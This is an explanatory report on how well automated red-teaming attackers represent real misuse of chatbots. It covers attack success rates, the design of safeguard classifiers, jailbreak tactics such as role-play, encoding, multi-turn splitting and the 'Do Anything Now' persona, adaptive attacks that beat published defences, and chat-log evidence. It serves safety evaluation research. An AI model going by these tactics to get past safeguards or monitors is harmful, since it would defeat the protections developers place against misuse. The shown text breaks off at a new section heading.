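# Checking whether automated attackers represent real misuse of AI systems

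## What automated adversaries are and why their realism matters

An automated adversary is a program, usually a language model, that writes attack conversations to test another model. AI developers use automated adversaries to test how well their systems withstand misuse, and they often summarize the results in one number, such as the share of attacks the system blocked. This number indicates how well the system would withstand misuse by real people only to the extent that the automated attacks resemble what those people try.

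There is little evidence on how closely automated attackers resemble real ones. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, identifies gaps in knowledge about how safeguards perform in the real world. It attributes these gaps partly to the pace of new releases, which makes it hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions.

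### Jailbreaks, safeguards and red teaming

Most chatbots have rules against giving certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input meant to make the model give such help anyway. The payload is the forbidden request, and the tactic is the method used to get past the safeguards, such as role-play, encoding the text, or spreading the request over several innocent-looking turns. The two need separate names because a test can get one right and the other wrong. The same payload can be used with many tactics, and some people use no tactic and simply ask.

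The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Developers train the model itself to refuse, and they add classifiers, which are separate models that score text for harmfulness. An input classifier checks what the user sends, while an output classifier checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off midway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pair for Anthropic's Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) merges the pair into one classifier that checks each answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless by itself. Developers can also monitor accounts over time and close those that repeatedly attempt misuse, although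 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some forms of misuse are hard to detect.

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone else does. It used to be a qualitative exercise, in which people probed a model and wrote up what they found. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red teams increasingly report numbers, above all the attack success rate: the share of attempts that a judge marks as having obtained forbidden help. The benchmark *HarmBench* (2024) gives the standard formula:

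ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here x₁ to x_N are the attacks, f(xᵢ) is the target model's reply to attack xᵢ, y is the forbidden behaviour, and c equals 1 if the reply shows that behaviour and 0 otherwise.

A success rate also depends on how tries are counted. HarmBench scores one reply per attack. Other testers count a case as broken if any of several tries succeeds, which gives a higher number for the same model. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time at prompt injection (planting instructions in material that an AI system reads). If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a ten-try rate of 50% would correspond to a one-try rate of just under 7%.

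Chouldechova and colleagues compare the attack success rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Both are measured on a sample to estimate something about a wider population, and the tester has to say which population that is. For a claim about misuse, the population is real attempts at misuse, but an automated adversary's attempts come from a different population.

### One pipeline, step by step

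An appendix to Sharma and colleagues' paper describes a pipeline for producing such samples. Anthropic used it to make training examples for its classifiers, but an evaluation pipeline would have the same parts.

First, a language model writes forbidden questions to serve as seed goals, or payloads. The questions span the categories listed in a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules describing which content is allowed and which is not. The attacker model then receives a payload, descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, and a request to invent new attacks. Anthropic uses a helpful-only model for this, which is trained to be useful but not to refuse.

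The attacker first outlines the conversation in stages, each representing a whole turn or part of one. It then samples text for each stage. Sharma and colleagues split the work this way to make the attacks long and complex enough.

Next, the target model answers, and a judge, also a helpful-only model, is prompted to assess whether each answer is a refusal and whether it is harmful under specific definitions. An attack counts as a success only if the answer is harmful and not a refusal. Successful attacks go into a pool, and later attempts draw examples from it to show the attacker what has worked.

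In the first version, the loop rewarded any attack that satisfied the judge, so many "successful" attacks had drifted from the original question and did not get an answer to it. Training on these attacks made the classifiers refuse too many harmless prompts. Sharma and colleagues added a second check, in which a model compares the target's answer with a helpful-only model's answer to the bare question and discards the attack if the two overlap too little.

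Other developers have designed their automated attackers differently. Meta's *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) searches for effective conversation starters and expands them into full conversations. For *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained the attacker itself. GPT-Red receives a reward when its attack succeeds, the models it attacks receive one for resisting, and both improve together. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on the comparable training stage of its recent production models.

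### Why developers use them

The most obvious reason to automate attacks is cost. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) makes the usual complaint that human red teams are slow, expensive and limited by what their members know. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking Anthropic's classifiers before publication. Automated tests are also easy to repeat. In *MatrAIx*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) simulate ordinary users rather than attackers. They expect first results within hours, where a human study can need weeks, and they can rerun the same trial after every change to a product. A developer who has just retrained a classifier wants to know whether it improved, and bringing in a new group of red teamers makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones.

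An unreleased model has no users, so there is no record of its misuse. Released models do have such a record, but it is in private conversations, which a developer may be reluctant to show its own testers, let alone outsiders. Sharma and colleagues kept production data out of the harmless examples they trained on and collected material from contractors instead.

They used real conversations only to measure how often the classifiers got in the way of legitimate users. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. To measure how well the classifiers stopped attacks, they used synthetic jailbreak attempts, and the guarded system refused over 95% of them. The paper's introduction reports both figures in the same paragraph, although only the first is based on real users' conversations.

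### What pulls synthetic attacks away from real ones

An automated attack pipeline keeps the tactics that succeed, while people keep trying tactics that mostly fail, so the pipeline's mix of attacks can drift away from theirs. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports on a red-teaming contest between humans and a model, in which the most successful family of tactics worked in 17.2% of dialogues and encoding worked in 9.4%. If an attacker model starts with equal numbers of both, and each round copies the mix of attacks that succeeded in the previous round, the ratio between them grows by a factor of about 1.8 per round. Even if people's habits stay the same, after five rounds the model's attacks from the stronger family outnumber its encoding attacks by about twenty to one.

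Real pipelines are less crude than this, but some select quite strongly for attacks that succeed. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reworks any new attack that succeeds less than 30% of the time on a validation set, then uses a memory of past success rates to guide its later choices. No human tactic in the contest reached a 30% success rate, though the target models were different.

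This effect may be large in Sharma and colleagues' tests. They removed from their synthetic set every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. A safety-trained Claude model from 2024, running without classifiers, gave harmful answers to 86% of the remaining prompts. On a sample of prompts from human red teamers, the corresponding rate was about 14%, and even a helpful-only model reached only about 16%. The same filter would therefore probably have removed most of the human prompts. The questions and grading thresholds differed between the two tests, and the filter cannot explain the whole gap, but it probably explains a substantial part of it.

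Wallace and colleagues encountered another form of selection. When they trained their attacker against a single model, it often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, so they restored variety by training it against many models at once. This variety follows the models' weaknesses and need not match the variety among people. Their jailbreak training also rejects attacks that already contain forbidden content and ask only for a translation or something similar, because a success would teach the user nothing new. This rule makes sense for training, but a test set built under it would omit such requests, however common they were among real users. In their tests, GPT-Red beat human red teamers on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, but it could still attack differently from people. They add in a footnote that humans may still find classes of attack it does not consider.

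The attacker model's tendencies also affect realism. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) asked language models for diverse simulated people and mostly got clusters of stereotypes, even when they explicitly told the models to vary them. They attribute this partly to training on human feedback, which pulls models towards agreeable, typical answers. An ordinary safety-trained model will also refuse to write some attacks, most likely those with the most harmful payloads, and nothing in the resulting set will show that they are missing. Helpful-only models reduce this problem, though Sharma and colleagues still had to filter refusals out of their generated data, and testers outside the large companies often have no access to such a model.

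Finally, someone has to write the seed requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined HarmBench and AdvBench, two lists of harmful requests that much later work builds on. Over 45% of the 520 entries in AdvBench were near-identical to another entry at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the entries were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of school maths problems of the same size. The wording was also blunt, with many phrases that openly stated a criminal purpose. Golchin and Wetter conclude that real attackers rarely write like this. The duplication finding is solid, since anyone can repeat the count. The conclusion about real attackers is weaker, because word counts within the lists cannot establish how real attackers write, and the contest record has a category for participants who got what they wanted by asking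 directly, without any technique.

### Plausibility, coverage and frequency

A set of synthetic attacks can be "realistic" in several senses. A single conversation is plausible if a reader would believe that a person wrote it. The whole set has good coverage if it contains the tactics that real users employ, regardless of how common each one is. It has the right frequencies if each tactic makes up the same share of the set as it does of real attempts.

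Take an invented chatbot, with invented numbers:

| Tactic | Share of real attempts | Share of synthetic set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, a plain request | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Role-play or fiction | 30% | 75% | 1% |
| False credentials | 10% | 25% | 1% |
| Request spread over many turns | 20% | 0% | 10% |

Suppose every synthetic conversation is well written, and reviewers who read a hundred of them find nothing odd. The set is plausible, but it covers only two of four tactics, and the missing two make up 60% of real attempts. It also overrepresents the tactics it includes, with role-play at 75% instead of 30%. The developer measures a success rate of 1%, while the rate among real attempts is 2.4%. Reading more conversations would not reveal the error, because it is in the mix of tactics and not in any single conversation.

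Researchers who simulate ordinary users have run into the same confusion. Li and colleagues, whose collection holds 8.3 billion artificial profiles, write that a collection meant to represent a population needs more than plausible individual profiles, and that fluent replies do not establish that a simulator behaves like a person. In their controlled study, the simulated users showed or suppressed a behaviour as assigned in 366 of 400 trials. This is good evidence that the models follow a profile, but it does not show whether people who fit the profile would act that way, or how many such people there are.

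Coverage and realistic frequencies can also conflict, because test sets are finite. If one real attempt in a thousand uses some tactic, a random sample of 500 attempts will miss it about 61% of the time. Paglieri and colleagues therefore argue that matching frequencies is the wrong aim for a stress test, where rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the worst failures. They say a generator should first span the whole range of behaviour. Their measure of range uses axes fixed in advance, so it misses any kind of variation that nobody listed, and this limit applies to attacks as well.

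A set built for coverage can overstate how often real attacks succeed. With equal numbers of all four tactics, the invented chatbot would show a success rate of 3% instead of 2.4%. Paglieri and colleagues point out that anyone can resample a set that covers the full range to match a target distribution. For the chatbot, weighting the four success rates by each tactic's real share gives 2.4% again. The set with only two tactics can't be corrected this way. Even with the full set, the correction requires the real shares, which have to come from records of what people did.

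## Deciding which real attempts the test should represent

Before collecting the real shares, a developer must decide whose attempts count. Testers of a homework helper for teenagers and testers of a coding agent for companies need different records. The decision also depends on what the developer wants to claim, because some claims about misuse do not involve real shares.

### Four claims and what each one needs

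| Claim | What the synthetic attacks need |
|---|---|
| A given share of real misuse attempts succeeds | Realistic frequencies, or full coverage plus real shares to reweight by |
| A route past the safeguards exists | A strong attacker, whether or not it resembles real users |
| System A is safer than system B | The same attempts for both and good coverage, plus realistic frequencies if each system is weaker on some tactics |
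| A monitor catches most misuse | Coverage and realistic frequencies, plus ordinary traffic for counting false alarms |

The success rate of misuse is an average over real attempts, so it depends on the mix of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts a related rate, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with the model GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy. To make this forecast, OpenAI took conversations that people had held with the previous model and had the new one write the last reply. A success rate would divide by attempts only, but this forecast divides by all turns, including those in which nobody attempts misuse. It would therefore fall if fewer people attempted misuse, even with the same safeguards.

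A test set can have the right mix of queries and still be too small. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its testers send. If one query in 100,000 produces a harmful answer, a test of 10,000 queries will find none about 90% of the time, while ten million queries after release will produce about a hundred. To address this, the paper scores how close each query comes to producing the behaviour, even when the sampled answer is harmless. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, across 25 rewrites of harmful queries, small changes in wording that kept the meaning shifted the chance of a harmful answer. Estimates over many queries predicted the risk on unseen ones, but an estimate for a single query did not. A tester therefore has to sample the ways people phrase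 a request as well as the requests themselves.

One successful attack is enough to show that a route past the safeguards exists, even if no real user would have thought of it. A failed search is harder to interpret because its value depends on how hard the attacker tried. OpenAI therefore reports that it spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work with many different payloads. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a worst-case score, in which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks.

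If one system resists every tactic better than another, it will fail less often under any mix of those tactics. Otherwise, which system fails less often depends on the mix. Suppose system A fails on 1% of role-play attempts and 10% of multi-turn attempts, while system B fails on 4% and 2%. If 90% of attempts are role-play and the rest are multi-turn, A fails 1.9% of the time and B 3.8%. If the two tactics are equally common, A fails 5.5% of the time and B 3%.

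*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open-weight systems using 24 seed prompts for each of eleven kinds of harm. Each prompt was sent both plainly and inside known jailbreak techniques, which separates a system's ordinary safety from its resistance to attack. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain prompts to 18.65% for the jailbreaks. Three systems, however, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that these systems may have refused because they recognized the form of a jailbreak, regardless of its content. Using the same number of prompts for each kind of harm is reasonable for ranking systems, but few products will have users who divide their attempts so evenly.

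The source of the attacks can also skew a comparison. For one of the Astra tests, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts from attacker models instructed to jailbreak its earlier models. Those earlier models naturally refused fewer of the prompts, as OpenAI acknowledges, so some of Astra's lead on this test may reflect how OpenAI chose them.

The claim that a monitor catches most misuse is partly about frequency, since "most" is a share, but it also depends heavily on coverage. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public safety classifiers (guardrails) on 1,445 prompts. The model with the best overall accuracy scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on new ones. Another model's score fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some guardrails had seen the public prompts in training. The first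 model's drop is good evidence that a high benchmark score can mislead. Neither of its scores estimates the share of real misuse it would catch, because neither set of prompts is a sample of real misuse.

### The probabilistic threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic threat model, M = (s, 𝒟, C), to state exactly what a success rate is supposed to measure.

- s is the success criterion, a rule that takes a reply and the request behind it and returns 1 if the reply is the undesirable behaviour and 0 if it is not.
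- 𝒟 is the goal distribution, which gives the probability of each forbidden request.
- C is the set of conditions: what the attacker knows, what resources it has and what constraints it works under.

These parts define a quantity to estimate, the attack success probability. If each request gets one try, it is

α = P[s(L(P); P) = 1], with P drawn from 𝒟,

where L(P) is the system's reply to request P. The measured attack success rate is an estimate of α. The tester cannot observe s or 𝒟 directly, so a judge stands in for s and a finite list of prompts stands in for 𝒟.

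In this definition only the goals have probabilities, while the tactic comes in through the conditions and the chosen jailbreak method. This works well for comparing jailbreak methods, because the experimenter chooses the method. Real users choose their own tactics, so a claim about misuse needs a distribution over pairs of goal and tactic:

α = Σ p(g, t) · q(g, t)

Here p(g, t) is the share of real attempts that use tactic t for goal g, and q(g, t) is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. The pairs of goal and tactic matter because people may prefer fiction for one kind of request and false credentials for another. A synthetic set could match the real share of each goal and each tactic but still pair them wrongly.

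The first of Chouldechova and colleagues' two requirements is conceptual coherence, meaning that the quantities behind two success rates must be worth comparing. They point to a 2023 jailbreak study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another, both against a Llama 2 model. The 89% came from choosing the best of 392 replies per request, while the 31% came from a single reply.

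Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) produced a reversal of this kind in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, an attack that rewrites the request beat one that uses nested fiction by 32 percentage points. After they changed the number of replies allowed and how the rewriting searches were arranged, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

Comparisons between kinds of harm raise a related problem. If a list contains easy questions about adult content and hard ones about hate speech, a difference in success rates could come entirely from the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues say the comparison makes sense if both sets of goals follow the distribution in actual user interactions. The difference then describes how the system behaves in typical use.

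The second requirement is measurement validity, which means that the prompts and the judge must measure the quantity that the threat model defines. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 "harmful" prompts that a 2024 comparison of jailbreaks had based on companies' usage policies. Models had complied with 31% to 52% of these prompts without any jailbreak. Many were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues then checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several only asked whether the model could do something forbidden.

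Ten prompts are too few to estimate how common this problem is across test sets, and people could disagree about what counts as "borderline". Still, the 2024 study had reported success rates of over 80% in this category as evidence that jailbreaks work.

Judges also cause errors, especially when real success is rare. If a judge recognizes a share TPR of true successes and marks a share FPR of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α), where α is the true success rate. With α at 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the measured rate is about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy for attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. The measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a model that also scored how specific and convincing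 the answer was. Many of the supposed successes on one model were just translations of the request back into English.

### The case for using only the strongest attacker

Many security researchers would not start from a sample of real attempts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a fixed collection of attacks cannot establish that a defence is robust. Attackers change their methods when they meet a new defence, so a collection made beforehand won't contain the attacks that matter. Security researchers have long assumed an attacker who knows how the system works and has ample computing power. By that standard, a record of past attempts mostly describes what people did against older defences.

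They tested this on twelve published defences, most of which had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. They used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries an input, observes how the defence responds and adjusts. Success rates rose above 90% against most of the twelve. Against one defence, the rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%. People in an accompanying contest did better than the automated search. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) applies this lesson to its own experiments. Every number it reports comes from an attacker that knows the defence, except for one defence where this was too expensive, which the paper marks as an exception.

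These results show that a defence can block the known attacks without being robust. They are much weaker evidence about how often misuse would succeed. Most of the twelve defences target prompt injection, and in the tests of detectors the automated attacker received the detector's confidence score, which an ordinary user would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues also say they did not try to measure how hard each defence is to break. Their success rates of over 90% apply to attackers with a large budget and useful feedback, who may be a small share of the people who attempt misuse.

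### What still requires a population

A frequency forecast has to average over the people who will use the product. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether a representative sample gives better forecasts than a deliberately difficult one. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using the method behind the harassment forecast. The difficult sample was OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had caused bad behaviour.

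One study used two sets of genuine user prompts, a representative sample and a set selected for difficulty, to predict how the real rates of different kinds of disallowed content would change between releases. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the representative sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, little better than chance. Selecting for difficulty apparently made the predictions much less accurate, and synthetic sets that select for successful attacks may have the same problem.

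For one release, the method's forecasts of exact rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and the forecast for one behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real environment. Changes in what users wrote contributed less, so the shifting attacks that Nasr and colleagues describe did not cause much trouble here. But this was mostly ordinary traffic over a few months, and the result may not carry over to determined attackers responding to a new defence.

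The right threshold for a monitor also depends on how common misuse is in the population. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, a million conversations produce about 90 correct flags and 5,000 false ones, so under 2% of flags are correct. If one in 100 is misuse, about 65% are correct. A team with a fixed number of reviewers might set very different thresholds in these two cases. Knowing how often the strongest adversary succeeds would not help the team choose between them.

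The commentary *GPT-5.6 The System Card* argues that it matters little that someone can obtain hateful statements with a jailbreak if such statements are rare in practice. This reasoning works for harms that are individually small, but not for help with a biological weapon, where one success could be catastrophic and the people most likely to cause harm have reason to keep trying.

Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. How useful this is depends on how common such attacks are. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of ordinary attempts and 90% of adaptive ones. If one attempt in a thousand is adaptive, about 1.1% of all attempts succeed. If one in ten is adaptive, 9.9% do. A worst-case test can estimate the 90% success rate, but estimating what share of attempts are adaptive requires records of real attempts.

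So Nasr and colleagues are right about claims of robustness and about rare, severe harms, while Williams and colleagues are right about frequencies. Thresholds and most decisions about what to fix first also depend on frequencies. But a frequency forecast assumes that users will keep behaving roughly as they have, and this assumption is weakest just after a new safeguard blocks a popular tactic.

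### Choices that define the population

A definition of the target population needs to specify the product and its version. Williams and colleagues left out API and enterprise traffic, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. There are good reasons for these exclusions, including privacy, but people who plan misuse may prefer those channels. The definition also needs to specify the safeguards. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the Astra model without the classifiers that protect it in production, so the results cover only one layer of the protection a user would face.

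Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where the definition should be the same in English and French but the measuring procedure has to differ. Likewise, a set of attacks translated from English could miss tactics that people try when they write in another language.

The period from which attempts are drawn matters because people's habits change. *WildChat* is a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues used it in place of recent traffic, their typical forecast error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, though WildChat also differs from current traffic in other ways. A long window provides more data and evens out seasonal changes, but a short, recent one is closer to the traffic the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues chose a long window and later concluded that recent data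 might have been better.

Skill is harder to observe. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulates two kinds of people choosing from a website where visitors vote on jailbreaks. Novices choose in proportion to a jailbreak's total votes, and experienced users in proportion to how quickly it is gaining them, so the two groups can favour different attacks on the same day. These behaviours are assumed, not measured, but they show why a description of "jailbreak users" needs to include their skill. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, found real jailbreak attempts no more complex than ordinary conversations, which is some reason not to assume that most users are experts.

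The tester also has to decide which kinds of harm to include and whether to give rare, severe attempts extra weight. Anyone who treated companies' published cases as the population of real attempts would give those cases extra weight without meaning to. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company found, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

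A tester can give severe attempts extra weight in two ways. The first is to include them more often than they occur in real use, then reweight the results to correct the overall rate, as with tactics. Williams and colleagues suggest doing this for rare failures, since a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The tester can instead keep the extra weight in the result by multiplying each success by the harm it would cause. This estimates expected harm rather than a success rate, and it depends on someone's judgement of how much worse one harm is than another.

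### Counting attempts and counting people

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a chatbot in one month, and every attempt has a 1% chance of success. Most people try once with a plain request and give up. A minority spread their requests over many turns and make 90 attempts each.

| | People | Attempts each | Total attempts | People who succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 900 | 1 | 900 | 9 |
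| Request spread over many turns | 100 | 90 | 9,000 | about 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 9,900 | about 69 |

Only 1% of attempts at misuse succeed, but almost 7% of people succeed at least once, because someone who makes 90 attempts has a 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, chance of at least one success. The most common tactic also depends on whether we count attempts or people. Multi-turn requests make up 91% of attempts but come from only 10% of people, so an automated attacker matched to attempts would write mostly multi-turn attacks, while one matched to people would write mostly plain requests.

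Now suppose the developer closes each account after ten attempts, and nobody opens a new one. The success rate per attempt stays at 1%, so a test that counts attempts would show no improvement. But the number of people who succeed falls from about 69 to about 19. The developer should count people to support a claim about how many obtain dangerous help, and attempts to plan how many conversations a monitor must process.

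The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are not. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unchanged requests to a 2023 Llama 2 model 100 times. By their stricter judge, half of the requests succeeded at least once and the rest never did, which suggests that some requests are much harder than others. Someone who keeps trying a hard request may never succeed, while someone who learns from each refusal may have a better than 60% chance of succeeding.

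Judge errors also accumulate when a test counts people instead of attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successes, and its errors are independent, someone who fails 90 times has a 60% chance of being counted as a successful misuser. A judge may therefore be accurate enough to count successful attempts but far too inaccurate to count successful misusers.

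## Records from chat logs, jailbreak communities and providers' misuse reports

A reference set is a collection of recorded human attempts used to represent the target population. An AI company can draw one from its own traffic. Everyone else depends mainly on chat logs that researchers release, prompts that people post in jailbreak communities, and companies' reports on the misuse they have caught. Chat logs contain both the tactic and the payload of each attempt, but they come from unusual groups of users. Community posts usually contain a tactic without a payload. Company reports describe what the most serious misusers wanted in more detail than how they worded their requests.

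### Public chat logs

Both large public logs come from free websites that researchers ran to collect conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a site that gave free access to ChatGPT, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the site collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

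This offer affected who came. Zhao and colleagues think most visitors had ties to the IT world, because the site ran on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Links to it also spread on Reddit, and anonymity may have attracted people who would be more guarded on a site that requires registration. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. People have reason to leave out embarrassing conversations when they publish their own, so the rate on the ordinary ChatGPT site at the time could have been anywhere between the two. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) also state in *JailbreakHunter* that anonymous public platforms see more jailbreak attempts than commercial ones. This is plausible, but they give it as background rather than as a finding.

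Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the flagged user messages in WildChat, so a reference set drawn from these messages would mostly represent people looking for erotica. A synthetic set could match it closely and still poorly represent attempts to get help with malware.

The other log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from April to August 2023 on a site where visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who released the log in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), say most users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) calls these conversations evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in them. Someone testing a model may open with a forbidden request just to see what happens,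 while someone who wants the answer may work up to it. The average conversation has only two user messages, so the log probably underrepresents attempts that spread a request over many turns.

The rate of jailbreak attempts also varied by model. Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as an attempt if the moderation tool flagged any of the user's messages. Attempts made up 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, but 22.8% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, a larger model from the same family. Vicuna-33B produced flagged text in 95% of the attempts on it. Visitors could choose their model, so people who wanted explicit stories may have settled on one that would write them. A few heavy users could also have raised the rate. So could scripts, since Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates and found clusters of messages built on a single template. Under any of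 these explanations, the rate of attempts on one model is a poor guide to the rate on another, even on the same site in the same months.

Many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of text circulating online, which makes them easy to count. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of the seven most prominent ones. The most used, a prompt for explicit interactive fiction, had 3,903 uses by 211 users, or about 18 each. "Do Anything Now", which asks the model to play a character without rules, had fewer uses, 2,337, but two and a half times as many users, 531, or about four uses each.

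A "user" in these logs is an internet address, so people are hard to count. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses a later, larger release of WildChat, treats its user-level results with caution for this reason. Its cleaning step removed 3,099 addresses that had produced 677,000 conversations, an average of over 200 each. The remaining 2.5 million conversations came from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 each. Many of these addresses may belong to people who visited once, but Zhao and colleagues found that some users' addresses changed mid-conversation. A persistent misuser could therefore appear in the log as many people.

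The larger release runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge spikes of non-conversational traffic, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses only conversations from before September 2024. The most recent part of the log, which would be the most useful for describing current users, is the least reliable.

### How complex real jailbreaks are

Creo and colleagues pooled 2,224,629 conversations from six datasets for their study of jailbreak complexity. About 90% came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The rest came from ShareGPT, OASST2, and red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023 and 2024.

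They used toxicity scores to sort the conversations into three types. A conversation counted as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5, as a successful jailbreak if the model's side did too, and as normal otherwise. They then sampled up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset, 103,981 in total. For each conversation, they computed twelve measures of the text, including its length, its variety of vocabulary, how much a compression program could shrink it, and how well a small language model could predict it.

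To compare two types of conversation, they used Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X is some measure of a random conversation of one type, and Y is the same measure of a random conversation of the other. A delta of 0 means neither type tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means one type always does. Creo and colleagues treat anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. Over 36 comparisons, the mean delta was 0.016, with a standard deviation of 0.085.

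The mean makes the differences look smaller than they are, because positive and negative values cancel out. The mean and standard deviation together imply a typical size of about 0.09, which is still below Creo and colleagues' threshold for a non-negligible difference. Three comparisons exceeded that threshold, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20, which means the jailbreak is longer in about 60% of random pairs. Creo and colleagues conclude that real jailbreaks have a practical limit on their complexity, not much above the complexity of ordinary chat.

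The calculation is sound, but the labels are a serious problem because a toxicity score does not detect tactics. *JailbreaksOverTime* provides a rough check. To clean a sample of WildChat, it generated new answers to the prompts with a Mistral model, then manually reviewed the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation tool flagged. Only 54 of these, under 5%, were jailbreaks. This check selected prompts by the model's answers and used a narrower definition of a jailbreak, so the percentage does not apply directly to Creo and colleagues' study. Still, it suggests that many of the "jailbreaks" in that study are sexual or abusive messages with no tactic, which would help explain why they resemble ordinary conversations.

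The labels also miss polite requests for dangerous help. A question about how to produce a toxin contains no insults or sexual language, so a toxicity classifier may well give it a low score. Creo and colleagues define jailbreaking as any conversation that results in harmful content, whatever the user intended, but their sorting rule counts a conversation as normal when a polite user gets a toxic answer. Both kinds of error mix the groups and push the measured differences between them towards zero.

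*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which selected jailbreaks by their tactics, found a larger difference in length. It collected prompts that people had posted online and found that jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 1.5 times as long as the other prompts. The two results are compatible because people who post a jailbreak are sharing a reusable template, while most people in a chat log are just typing a message.

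Text complexity is also a poor measure of skill. Pasting a long template from a forum takes no skill, while splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions may take a lot of skill and still produce simple sentences. The study is decent evidence that people who write toxic messages to chatbots write much like everyone else, but weak evidence about how sophisticated real attackers are.

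Creo and colleagues found the largest differences between the two years of the DEF CON event, with a delta of −0.45 for conversation length and 0.39 for compressibility. The delta for length means that a random conversation from one year was longer than a random conversation from the other over 70% of the time. Specialist communities differed less from the general public than the two years' DEF CON participants differed from each other, and Creo and colleagues take this as a sign that different groups of users are much alike. But it could also mean that an event's tasks, rules and models affect how people write more than their community does. In that case, a tester who wants to represent "hackers" cannot rely on a single event.

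### Prompts that people share

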